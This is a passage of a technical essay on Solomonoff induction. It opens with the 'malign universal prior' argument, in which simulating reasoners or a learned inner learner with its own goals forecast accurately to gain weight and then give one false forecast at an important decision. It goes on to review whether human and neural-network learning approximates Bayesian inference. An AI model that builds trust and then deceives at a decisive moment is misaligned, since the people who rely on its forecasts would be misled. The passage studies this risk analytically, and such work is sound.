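Some of the unreadable programs might contain reasoners with their own goals. In 2016 Paul Christiano argued that the universal prior is "malign" because such reasoners could control part of its forecasts. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) details the argument.

Suppose we use the universal prior to forecast what someone will type next. One program simulates the person and the room. Another simulates the whole universe from its beginning and picks out the typing. The second may be shorter, because the universe may have started in a very simple state and the prior ignores running time. A third might simulate a different universe, whose inhabitants simulate ours.

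A universe can have a very short description. Xu estimates that the rules of the Game of Life take about 6 bytes in a suitable programming language. He allows 8 bytes for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and 2 for a rule that selects the output. The total is 16 bytes, though the figure for the starting pattern is a guess, and Xu gives a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes. He thinks the observations before an important decision contain at least a million bytes of information. Any program that fits them must be about that long, so including the description of an extra universe would add little to its length.

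If intelligent beings evolve in such a universe, they may discover that their physics is a short program. They could infer that their world contributes to the universal prior, and try to influence other worlds where people rely on that prior. They would do this through an output channel, which is the part of their world that the program prints. In Xu's example, a program simulates our universe and, from the year 2100, every hour prints a 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and a 0 otherwise. People could then control a tiny part of the universal prior by moving iron to and from the Moon.

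The reasoners would first send accurate forecasts of what their targets will observe, so that their program keeps its weight. At an important decision, they would send a false forecast. This plan adds nothing to the program's length, because the reasoners think of it themselves. They can also ignore most possible targets. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion worlds use a version of the prior that favours the reasoners' universe, and that one decision in a thousand is important. Concentrating on those cases would multiply their program's weight there by 10^9 to 10^12, as if the program were 30 to 40 bits shorter.

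The convergence theorem doesn't prevent this. If the reasoners' program is 20 bits shorter than an accurate description of the world and has predicted equally well, it has about a million times the weight. When it then gives a false forecast, the prior assigns the true outcome a probability of about one in a million. This adds only 20 bits to the total surprisal, and the theorem allows thousands if the world takes thousands of bits to describe.

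### Whether the simulations would outweigh the real world

Wyeth at first doubted Christiano's malign prior argument. He thought that if the universal prior gives a high probability to our living in a simulation, we should take that possibility seriously too, rather than see it as an attack on the prior. He also thought that adding a second universe to a hypothesis would only make it longer. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (April 2025), he accepted that the argument "isn't obviously logically flawed". In the post, Predictoria is the world that uses the prior, and Adversaria is the simulators' world.

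He changed his mind because the universal prior does not assume that a predictor is using it. We know that anyone who makes inferences about our universe is a physical part of it, but M makes no allowance for this. Its hypotheses include sequences recorded inside a star or in a cloud of dust, so an honest program must use some of its bits to specify a robot's camera. The simulators care only about decision-makers, so a program that runs Adversaria does not need most of those bits.

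Wei Dai had compared the lengths of the two programs in reply to Wyeth's earlier criticism. If both worlds have the same laws of physics P, the lengths are roughly

real world: K(P) + K(start of Predictoria | P) + K(location of the planet)

simulation: K(P) + K(start of Adversaria | P) + K(location of the simulation)

Dai argued that these could be nearly equal, and that if Adversaria ran a trillion simulations, together they would far outweigh the real world. Wyeth denied that a trillion simulations have a trillion times the weight of one. Specifying one simulation out of a trillion takes about 40 bits, which divides its weight by about a trillion, so all of them together have roughly the weight that a single simulation would have if it were the only one.

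The result then depends on how many bits each program needs to locate the observer. Suppose the honest program needs 200 bits to locate the camera among all the places in the universe, while the other needs an extra 100 bits to describe Adversaria and 40 to select a simulation. The second program is then 60 bits shorter, so it has about 10^18 times the weight. But Wyeth notes that the honest program could search only places with intelligent life. Because Adversaria produces intelligence, defining "intelligence" should not take many more bits than describing Adversaria's physics. If the honest program used the same 100 bits for this definition and another 40 to select a decision-maker, the two programs would be about equally long. Wyeth concludes that Adversaria has no drastic advantage at the start.

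Wyeth compares the argument to a proof of God's existence. In that proof, being a thinking being instead of a rock is surprising, so a thinking creator who cares about such beings probably exists, and we should find out what He wants. Wyeth thinks this argument has more force under the universal prior than it would for us, because under that prior, running inside a robot is a surprise that needs explaining.

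The threat should fade as time passes without interference. A program must specify when the simulators will intervene, and fewer than 2^20 moments (about a million) can be described in fewer than 20 bits. Such simple moments become rarer as a history grows longer. Wyeth accepts that the threat could take many years to fade and would remain greatest around important events. Dai also suggested that the simulators could stop a simulation after intervening and start a new one from an untouched copy, which would keep their total weight from falling.

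A different prior may not solve the problem. In *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024), David Matolcsi says that a more general argument can replace the part about Solomonoff induction. Wyeth agreed that other priors could be vulnerable, but thought most of his objections would apply to them too.

### The unproved premises

Wyeth lists several requirements, and nobody has proved that any universe meets them. Adversaria must be simple, and intelligent life must evolve there fairly early, because specifying a very late time may take too many bits. Its inhabitants must care a great deal about other worlds and have enormous computing power. If there are rival simulators, they may need to coordinate. Xu replies that 100 equally influential groups could each act with probability 1%, giving each a hundredth of the resources in expectation. Predictoria must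 also be computable, and its inhabitants must be able to reason about Adversaria well enough to guess what it wants.

Another difficulty is that the simulators live in a computable universe, but the universal prior is incomputable. In *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024), nostalgebraist points out that they therefore cannot simulate anyone who uses the prior itself. They can only study people who use a practical substitute, which would probably favour fast programs. A program that simulates a whole universe is extremely slow, so the simulators would have little weight in the kind of prior they could study.

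A commenter answered that influencing a process doesn't require simulating all of it. One of ten experts advising a government can guess which signs of competence officials look for without building a copy of the government. The commenter also thought that theorists could ignore small errors in the simulators' approximation. In reply, nostalgebraist gave an example from fluid dynamics: the layer of air next to an aircraft's wing is very thin but crucial for predicting the forces on the wing. The simulators would also be modelling a prior that contains simulators modelling a prior, and the errors might grow at each level. Neither side has a formal model that would settle the matter.

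The simulators also cannot see which part of their world the program prints. A critic in the discussion under *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* imagined a program with 80 instructions that might each print a 0, a 1 or nothing. Specifying one of the 3^80 combinations takes about 127 bits. Without evidence about which combination is right, the simulators can only guess, however intelligent they are. Christiano replied that honest programs have the same problem, because an arbitrary camera on Earth is a very unlikely output channel. A civilisation could ignore the channels it cannot affect and try many others at once, for example by arranging matter in star-sized patterns or building a quadrillion cameras. This is a good reply to the claim that intelligence gives no advantage, but it depends on intuitions about which output rules are short.

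Wyeth guesses that the universal prior is not malign in practice. Any real machine would have to approximate the prior, and he leaves open whether the argument applies to approximations. One commenter on his post preferred to consider only programs up to a fixed length that finish within a fixed time, which gives a similar limit on total error. Another objected that our universe would take far too long to simulate, so true physics would not be among the hypotheses. The search might instead find an efficient learning algorithm with its own goals, which could predict well for years and then make one false forecast when that would serve those goals.

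The first commenter doubted that such a learner would win, because a general learner that must find the right predictor and then run it will almost never be the shortest way to write that predictor. The second replied that a description of a moderately complex world could easily be longer than a program that learns about it. The coin example partly supports the second commenter, since the winning hypothesis there is a learner. But that learner only counts heads and tails, and nobody has shown that a richer world would favour a learner with goals.

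## What human minds and trained networks appear to do

Human brains and large neural networks are the most general learners available to study today. If universal inference is the core of general intelligence, at least one of them should use something like it, and if general learners tend to converge on it, both should have done so. Psychologists cannot read a person's hypotheses directly from the brain, so they compare people's judgments with the outputs of Bayesian models.

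### Guessing from a few samples

People's guesses, averaged over a group, often match the Bayesian posterior closely, but each person behaves as if they had drawn only one or a few hypotheses at random from that posterior. If the posterior probability that a coin is two-headed is 0.7, an ideal guesser always guesses "two-headed", but only about 70% of people who each draw one sample would.

Vul, Goodman, Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2014), in *One and Done?*, used a calculation, not a new experiment, to test whether this is a mistake when drawing samples takes time. In the coin example, someone who acts on one sample is right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. Following the majority of three samples raises this to about 0.61, and unlimited samples raise it only to 0.7. Suppose each guess takes one second, plus a twentieth of a second for each sample. In an hour, someone who draws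 one sample per guess gets about 1,990 guesses right, and someone who draws three gets about 1,920. Vul and colleagues found that, for plausible sampling times, people who make many decisions often do best overall with very few samples.

The calculation answers an objection to the idea that human thought is Bayesian at its core, since crude sampling no longer counts against it. But it doesn't show that brains sample from a posterior, because people who had learned to guess each option about as often as it turns out right would behave the same way. The experimenter also usually supplies a short list of hypotheses in such tasks, and someone can be Bayesian about two coins without having a prior over programs.

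### Learning a new character from one example

Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum came closer to Solomonoff's idea in *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (2015), because their hypotheses are programs. Their model represents a handwritten character as a small program that draws strokes, with some random variation each time it runs. The model learned from some alphabets which strokes and joins are common. Given one example of a character from an unfamiliar alphabet, it searches for the drawing programs most likely to have produced it.

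In one test, people and machines saw a new character and had to find another drawing of it among 20 characters. People were wrong 4.5% of the time and the model 3.3%, while a standard neural network of the time was wrong 13.5% of the time. In another test, judges tried to tell the model's drawings from people's and were right only 52% of the time. Later neural networks, usually with more training data, have reached error rates similar to the model's.

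This is some evidence that people learn certain concepts by inferring programs, which would be a claim about the core of their cognition. However, the researchers chose a language for the model that can describe only pen strokes, and much of the model's ability to learn from one example comes from that choice. A learner that started from a universal prior would have to discover strokes from data.

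### Intractable inference and flexible priors

Many Bayesian models of the mind require more computation than a brain could do. With 40 possible causes, each present or absent, there are about a trillion combinations to compare. Defenders usually reply that brains approximate the answer, for example by sampling. *Bayesian Intractability Is Not an Ailment That Approximation Can Cure* (Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij, 2011) pointed to proofs that approximation can be intractable too. For some of the problems psychologists had proposed, no method can be relied on to get close to the right answer in a reasonable time, unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false.

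These proofs concern the hardest cases, which a brain may rarely meet. Kwisthout and colleagues accepted that brains might run such algorithms but argued that a theorist then has to identify the restrictions that make the problem manageable. This applies even more to universal inference, whose hypotheses include all these hard problems and many harder ones. If human inference is a restricted version of it, the restrictions probably explain much of what people can do.

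Bowers and Davis (2012), in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*, complained that researchers can choose priors after the fact to fit almost any result. In the earlier example of a drawer with a fair coin and a two-headed coin, suppose someone sees one head and says that the coin is two-headed with probability 0.9. The right answer is 2/3 if each coin was equally likely at the start. But 0.9 is also the correct Bayesian answer for someone whose prior probability for the two-headed coin was 9/11, and every other answer between 0 and 1 has a prior that produces it.

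The charge is fair for a single answer but weaker when one prior has to fit several. After a second head, the person who started at 9/11 should say 18/19, or about 0.95, and any other answer counts against the model. Researchers can also measure some priors separately, for instance by asking people how long films usually last before asking them to predict a particular film's length. Nobody has separately measured a universal prior over everything a person might believe. For any finite set of answers, a theorist could find a universal machine that makes them look reasonable.

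More behavioural data alone won't settle whether human brains are Bayesian. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a language model, Centaur, on more than 10 million choices that over 60,000 people had made in 160 experiments. Centaur predicted the choices of new participants better than existing psychological models in almost every experiment. But a network could imitate people this well whether or not their brains are Bayesian, so Centaur's success is little evidence of how people make their choices.

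### Why predicting text resembles Solomonoff induction

Researchers can inspect and retrain networks, so the evidence about them is more direct than the evidence about human minds. Most current language models are transformers, networks that predict the next symbol from all the preceding symbols in a window of limited length. During training, the loss on each symbol is the symbol's surprisal, −log₂ p, where p is the probability the network gave to that symbol.

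Solomonoff's theorems limit the same loss. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026) explains that this loss, added up over a text, is also the number of bits a compression program using the network's forecasts would need to store the text. Training therefore reduces a loss on which Solomonoff induction does nearly as well as any computable predictor.

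Two predictors can share a measure of success and still differ. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, emphasise that the loss is lowest when the network reproduces whatever distribution its training data came from. The loss does not give short programs more weight. The best network trained only on tosses of a fair coin always forecasts 1/2 and cannot learn about any other coin.

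Varied data can supply what the loss leaves out. Suppose each training sequence comes from a new coin, as with the earlier machine that replaces its coin every 100 tosses. The network again predicts best by following Laplace's rule. After training, its parameters are fixed, but its forecasts still respond to the tosses in its input. Researchers call this in-context learning. Genewein and colleagues describe it as amortised Bayesian inference, because training does the heavy computation once and the network can then adapt quickly to each new sequence.

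If the training data come from a range of sources, the best possible network forecasts like the Bayesian average ξ, with each source weighted by how often it supplies the data. If these weights matched the universal prior, the network would be a Solomonoff inductor. For an ordinary language model, the source weights depend on what people wrote and what engineers chose to include.

This gives some support to Wyeth's conjecture that transformers succeed because their training is a smooth version of the problem that Solomonoff induction solves. The trained network is a better candidate for an approximate Solomonoff inductor than the training procedure, which does not weigh programs. Nobody writes the network's method of inference by hand, so finding the same method in many networks would be evidence that it is a convergent algorithm.

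### Training networks on random programs

Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, tested the idea by training networks on data whose distribution approximates the universal prior. They generated random programs in a language with seven instructions, ran each for up to 1,000 steps, and trained the networks to predict the outputs, each up to 256 symbols long. They proved that a perfect learner would approach Solomonoff induction as the limits on program length, running time and output grew.

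Grau-Moya and colleagues trained five kinds of network, each in three sizes. These were transformers, plain recurrent networks, and three more elaborate recurrent designs. A plain recurrent network reads one symbol at a time and carries a memory forward. Of the more elaborate designs, the LSTM controls what it keeps in memory, and the other two add a stack or a tape. They trained each network on 64 million sequences. For comparison, they also trained networks on 15 algorithmic tasks, such as reversing a string, and on sequences from random context trees, the hypotheses that the Monte Carlo agent used.

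The context trees gave the clearest result, because the exact Bayesian predictor for them, context-tree weighting, is fast enough to run. The largest transformers matched its performance, and the largest LSTMs came very close. Even on individual sequences, the transformer's forecasts were almost identical to those of the exact method. In earlier work that Genewein and colleagues review, LSTMs trained on coin tosses had also matched the exact forecasts, and their internal states tracked the numbers of heads and tails. Those internal states are evidence about how the networks computed their forecasts, although the task was very simple.

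Grau-Moya and colleagues could not compare the networks exactly with the ideal predictor on the random programs, so they used an upper limit on the ideal predictor's loss. They calculated this limit from the length of the program that produced each output, after removing useless instructions. All the networks had a loss below this limit. Larger networks did better than smaller ones, and outputs of longer programs were harder to predict.

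A network can beat the limit and still predict much worse than the ideal predictor. Suppose a 40-bit program produced an output. The ideal predictor's total surprisal is then at most 40 bits, but it could be 15 bits if many other programs produce the same output. A network with a total of 35 bits would beat the limit but still be 20 bits worse than the ideal. The experiment therefore shows that networks can discover exact Bayesian prediction for a restricted set of sources, but only that they learned many of the patterns for a universal set.

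The networks also did worse on sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times the training length. The transformers failed badly, while the LSTMs got only moderately worse. Context-tree weighting works at any length. A network can therefore match a Bayesian method at the lengths it was trained on without having learned a rule that works for longer sequences.

Most random programs print something uninteresting, so Grau-Moya and colleagues used a statistical model to generate programs with interesting outputs 137 times as often. They proved that, under mild conditions, a generator biased in this way still gives a universal prior, though for a different universal machine. This lets engineers favour data that resemble human tasks, but it also makes the label "universal" less informative, since it can apply to very different training sets.

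Some skill carried over to other tasks. Transformers trained on random programs became slightly more accurate on the algorithmic tasks, and LSTMs trained this way predicted context trees better than guessing would. In *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025), Peter Bloem generated data by repeatedly passing random strings through randomly initialised networks, then trained new networks on the results before they saw any real data. These networks could predict several kinds of real sequence without further training, and larger ones did better. When Bloem then trained them on real data, they learned faster and generalised better than networks that started from scratch. Training on arbitrary computation evidently helps networks predict other data, as one would expect if general predictors converge on some shared methods, but neither study shows that those methods are Solomonoff's.

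### Small average errors and large rare ones

The theorem about training applies to a perfect learner, which real networks only approximate. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) worked out how much of Solomonoff's guarantee still holds for an approximate learner. Let η be the network's extra surprisal, in bits, compared with the ideal average ξ when the data come from ξ itself. The extra squared error is at most about 0.69η when averaged over sources weighted by their priors, but for a particular source with weight w it can be as large as a constant times η/w.

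The proof shows how this happens. Suppose η is 0.01 bits and a source begins with a string to which the prior gives a probability of only 2^(−30). If coin tosses replace the forecasts that follow this string, each replacement adds at most one bit of loss, and only when the string appears, so about 10.7 million replacements keep the expected loss within the limit of 0.01 bits. On this source the string always appears, so all these forecasts are useless. An ideal predictor would have a total squared error of at most about 21 on a source with this weight, while the altered predictor has an error of more than 5 million.

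Li and Teng proved that, for the universal prior, infinitely many sources allow errors of this order. Their construction is a worst case, and nothing suggests that training tends to produce it. But it means that a network can score almost perfectly on average and still lack the property that makes Solomonoff induction attractive, the ability to learn every computable source with total error limited by the source's complexity.

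The choice of universal machine also matters more for an approximate predictor than for the ideal one. If two machines can simulate each other with interpreters of 20 bits, switching between them adds at most 20 bits to the ideal predictor's surprisal. Li and Teng's limit for an approximate predictor contains the term 4^20 × η, or about a trillion times η. They suggest reserving part of the training data for important but rare families of tasks. If one family gets 1% of the data, its limit depends on 100η, however rare the family was before. This is good advice for training a network, but people must know in advance which rare tasks matter.

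### Text models that compress images

Before 2025, the most striking evidence that language models are general predictors came from compression. Grégoire Delétang and colleagues used models trained on text to compress a gigabyte of text, images or sound. Genewein and colleagues report the compressed size as a percentage of the original:

| Method | Text | Images | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip, a general compressor | 48.1 | 68.6 | 38.5 |
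| PNG, made for images | 80.6 | 61.7 | 37.6 |
| FLAC, made for sound | 88.9 | 60.9 | 30.3 |
| Transformer with 3.2 million parameters | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 |
| Llama 2, with 7 billion | 8.9 | 53.4 | 23.1 |
| Chinchilla, with 70 billion | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 |

The small transformer more than doubled the size of images and sound, so only much larger models could handle unfamiliar kinds of data. Those models must have picked up patterns in the images from the context, as a universal predictor would.

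The table leaves out the size of the models. If the compressed file has to include Chinchilla itself, it takes up about 140 times as much space as the original gigabyte. Solomonoff's prior also penalizes long programs, and would give one this long almost no weight on so little data. Later work found that networks of up to 20 million parameters can beat standard compressors even when their own size is included, but only on the kinds of data they were trained on. The results therefore support the claim that large networks predict many kinds of data well, but don't show that the networks prefer short explanations.

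### Whether in-context learning is Bayesian

A Bayesian's forecasts should not drift in a predictable direction. Suppose someone using Laplace's rule has seen three heads and one tail, so the forecast for another head is 4/6, or 2/3. If the next toss is a head, the forecast rises to 5/7, and if it is a tail, it falls to 4/7. The average of these two forecasts, weighted by the probabilities of heads and tails, is 2/3 × 5/7 + 1/3 × 4/7 = 2/3, the same as the current forecast. Fabian Falck and colleagues tested language models for this property in 2024 and found systematic violations.

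Genewein and colleagues reply that the theory predicts Bayesian forecasts only for a perfectly trained network, and that Falck's result measures how far real models fall short of that. They read the theorem correctly, but if every departure from Bayes' rule counts as imperfect training, the claim that real models are Bayesian has little content until someone measures how large the departures are.

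Zenil and colleagues tried to measure it for 26 models with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters. They listed 177,591 simple rules for generating sequences of the digits 0, 1 and 2, from "always 1" to rules in which each digit depends on the previous two. They compared each model's forecasts with those of a simple counting method, which predicts each digit from how often it has appeared. Any Bayesian average that gives this method a weight of 1/10 can have a total surprisal at most log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, above the method's. All 26 models exceeded this limit on at least one sequence of 24 digits. On their worst sequences, the best model's total surprisal was 4.5 bits above the counting method's, the median model's 36.5 bits and the worst model's 128 bits.

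The limit of 3.32 bits is somewhat arbitrary, because a Solomonoff inductor could exceed it if the counting method took, say, 10 bits to write on its universal machine. The inductor's gap would eventually stop growing, though. Zenil and colleagues followed some of the models to 256 digits. Three settled at 7 to 13 bits, as a Bayesian average with a smaller weight on the counting method would. Three others kept falling further behind, which is better evidence against them than exceeding the limit. But these tests used bare strings of digits, a very unusual input for a language model, and some results changed when the researchers put spaces between the digits.

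The same paper compares explicit searches through programs with a small transformer. Each method was given the first 16 bits of a sequence and predicted the next 64. The transformer got 54% right, a search that favoured short programs got 65%, and a search that weighted all the surviving programs equally got 75%. The comparison disadvantaged the transformer, which had no training beyond those 16 bits, while the searches started with a list that contained the true rule. The results also suggest that having the right hypotheses mattered more than preferring short ones.

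Zenil and colleagues do not claim that networks can never carry out such inference. They exclude recent systems such as Fable and Astra from their conclusion because, in their view, these systems also build and test explicit models. An agent that writes programs to explain its data and checks their predictions searches a space of programs, as Solomonoff induction does. But it considers very few of them, and its training determines which ones. It therefore looks more like an agent that has converged on using programs as hypotheses than one with a universal prior at the core of its cognition.

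Forecasts that fit a Bayesian pattern wouldn't show how they were produced, because different procedures can give the same answers, as with the machine that displayed posteriors from a printed card. Some studies in Genewein and colleagues' review found that transformers can learn new relationships from their input by a process resembling gradient descent, the method engineers use to train networks. Another found that the estimates these internal methods produce come to agree with Bayesian ones as networks grow.

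### Do networks prefer simple functions?

A network with random parameters computes some function even before training. Over many random draws of the parameters, some functions turn up much more often than others. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) treats these frequencies as a prior over functions that map a list of yes-or-no inputs to one yes-or-no output. With seven inputs there are 128 possible lists and therefore 2^128 functions. The prior strongly favours simple functions, such as one that always returns "yes".

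Roughly 2^K functions have a complexity of K bits, so complicated functions vastly outnumber simple ones. Mingard and colleagues found that the preference for simplicity cancels this growth. If each function of complexity K has a probability of about 2^(−K), every level of complexity has about the same total probability, and the network can learn a simple function when the data support one. If all functions were weighted equally, almost all those that fit the training data would be complicated and would do no better than chance on new inputs. Combining this preference for simplicity with the data accurately predicted what networks learn in ordinary training.

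Networks share the pattern 2^(−K) with Solomonoff's universal prior, but Sterkenburg rejects the conclusion that they therefore contain an approximation of it. Kolmogorov complexity is incomputable, so Mingard and colleagues measured complexity with Lempel-Ziv compression, which looks for repeated blocks. A short program can print the digits of π, but the digits contain few useful repetitions, so by this measure they are almost as complex as random digits. Any real predictor favours what is short in some particular computable code, and Sterkenburg thinks it means little to call one such code a stand-in for the universal prior.

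Engineers often penalise large parameters during training, and *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that this standard practice is "already a very strong prior for algorithmic simplicity". The result concerns the network with the smallest parameters that fits the data, which training may not find. If that minimum does track Kolmogorov complexity in general, no training procedure can find it reliably, because Kolmogorov complexity is incomputable.

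Even a real preference for simplicity needs a justification. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) discusses networks that fit their training data perfectly and still predict well, and argues that their preference for simple functions is "a special and substantive assumption about what models are good" rather than a general principle of good method. The choice of language in which to measure simplicity is part of that assumption. This seems right, and it agrees with the earlier conclusion that Solomonoff's theorems do not justify Ockham's razor.

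Of the findings about networks, the preference for simplicity is still the most suggestive about the core of an agent's cognition. It is present before training, so the network did not learn it, and it continues to shape which solutions training finds. An account of that core has to include it. But the clearest evidence comes from studies of small functions with a fixed number of inputs, whereas the universal prior covers every program, including those that run for a very long time.

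### General agents and world models

The best candidate for a proved case of convergence concerns models of the world. Jonathan Richens and colleagues argue in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its environment. An agent's choices between goals reveal what it expects. Suppose pulling a lever sometimes lights a lamp. An experimenter lets an agent choose whether to aim for the lamp lighting at most 50 times in 100 pulls or more than 50 times. A competent agent chooses the more likely outcome. The experimenter then raises the threshold to 60, 70 and 80. If the agent switches from "more than" to "at most" at about 70, it acts as though the lever works about 70% of the time.

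By repeating this for every action and situation, the experimenter can reconstruct the probabilities of each action's outcomes. This works even if the agent was not built with a model and never states these probabilities. Because they can be recovered from the agent's behaviour, which depends on its internal state, Richens and colleagues conclude that the internal state must encode them. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to partial observation and randomness.

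Evidence also comes from inside networks. Genewein and colleagues describe a network trained only to predict moves in the board game Othello, which developed an internal representation of the board. Researchers found that some layers of Leela Chess Zero, a chess-playing network, represent future positions.

The theorem measures generality by the goals an agent can achieve, so it avoids the circularity that threatens claims about convergent algorithms. It covers agents of many designs, including ones nobody has built. It shows what information these agents share, but not how they store or use it. One agent might run a detailed simulation, while another has the same information spread across thousands of rules of thumb.

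Needing a world model doesn't imply having a universal prior either. A model describes how one environment works, while a prior also assigns probabilities to environments the agent has never met and determines how quickly it would learn them. Suppose one agent began with a universal prior and another with a short list of possible levers that happened to include the right one. After enough pulls, both would expect the lamp to light 70% of the time, and the experimenter would recover the same model from each. A third agent might have the 70% figure built in and be unable to learn any other. As with the printed card, the experimenter would have to change the set-up to tell the three apart.
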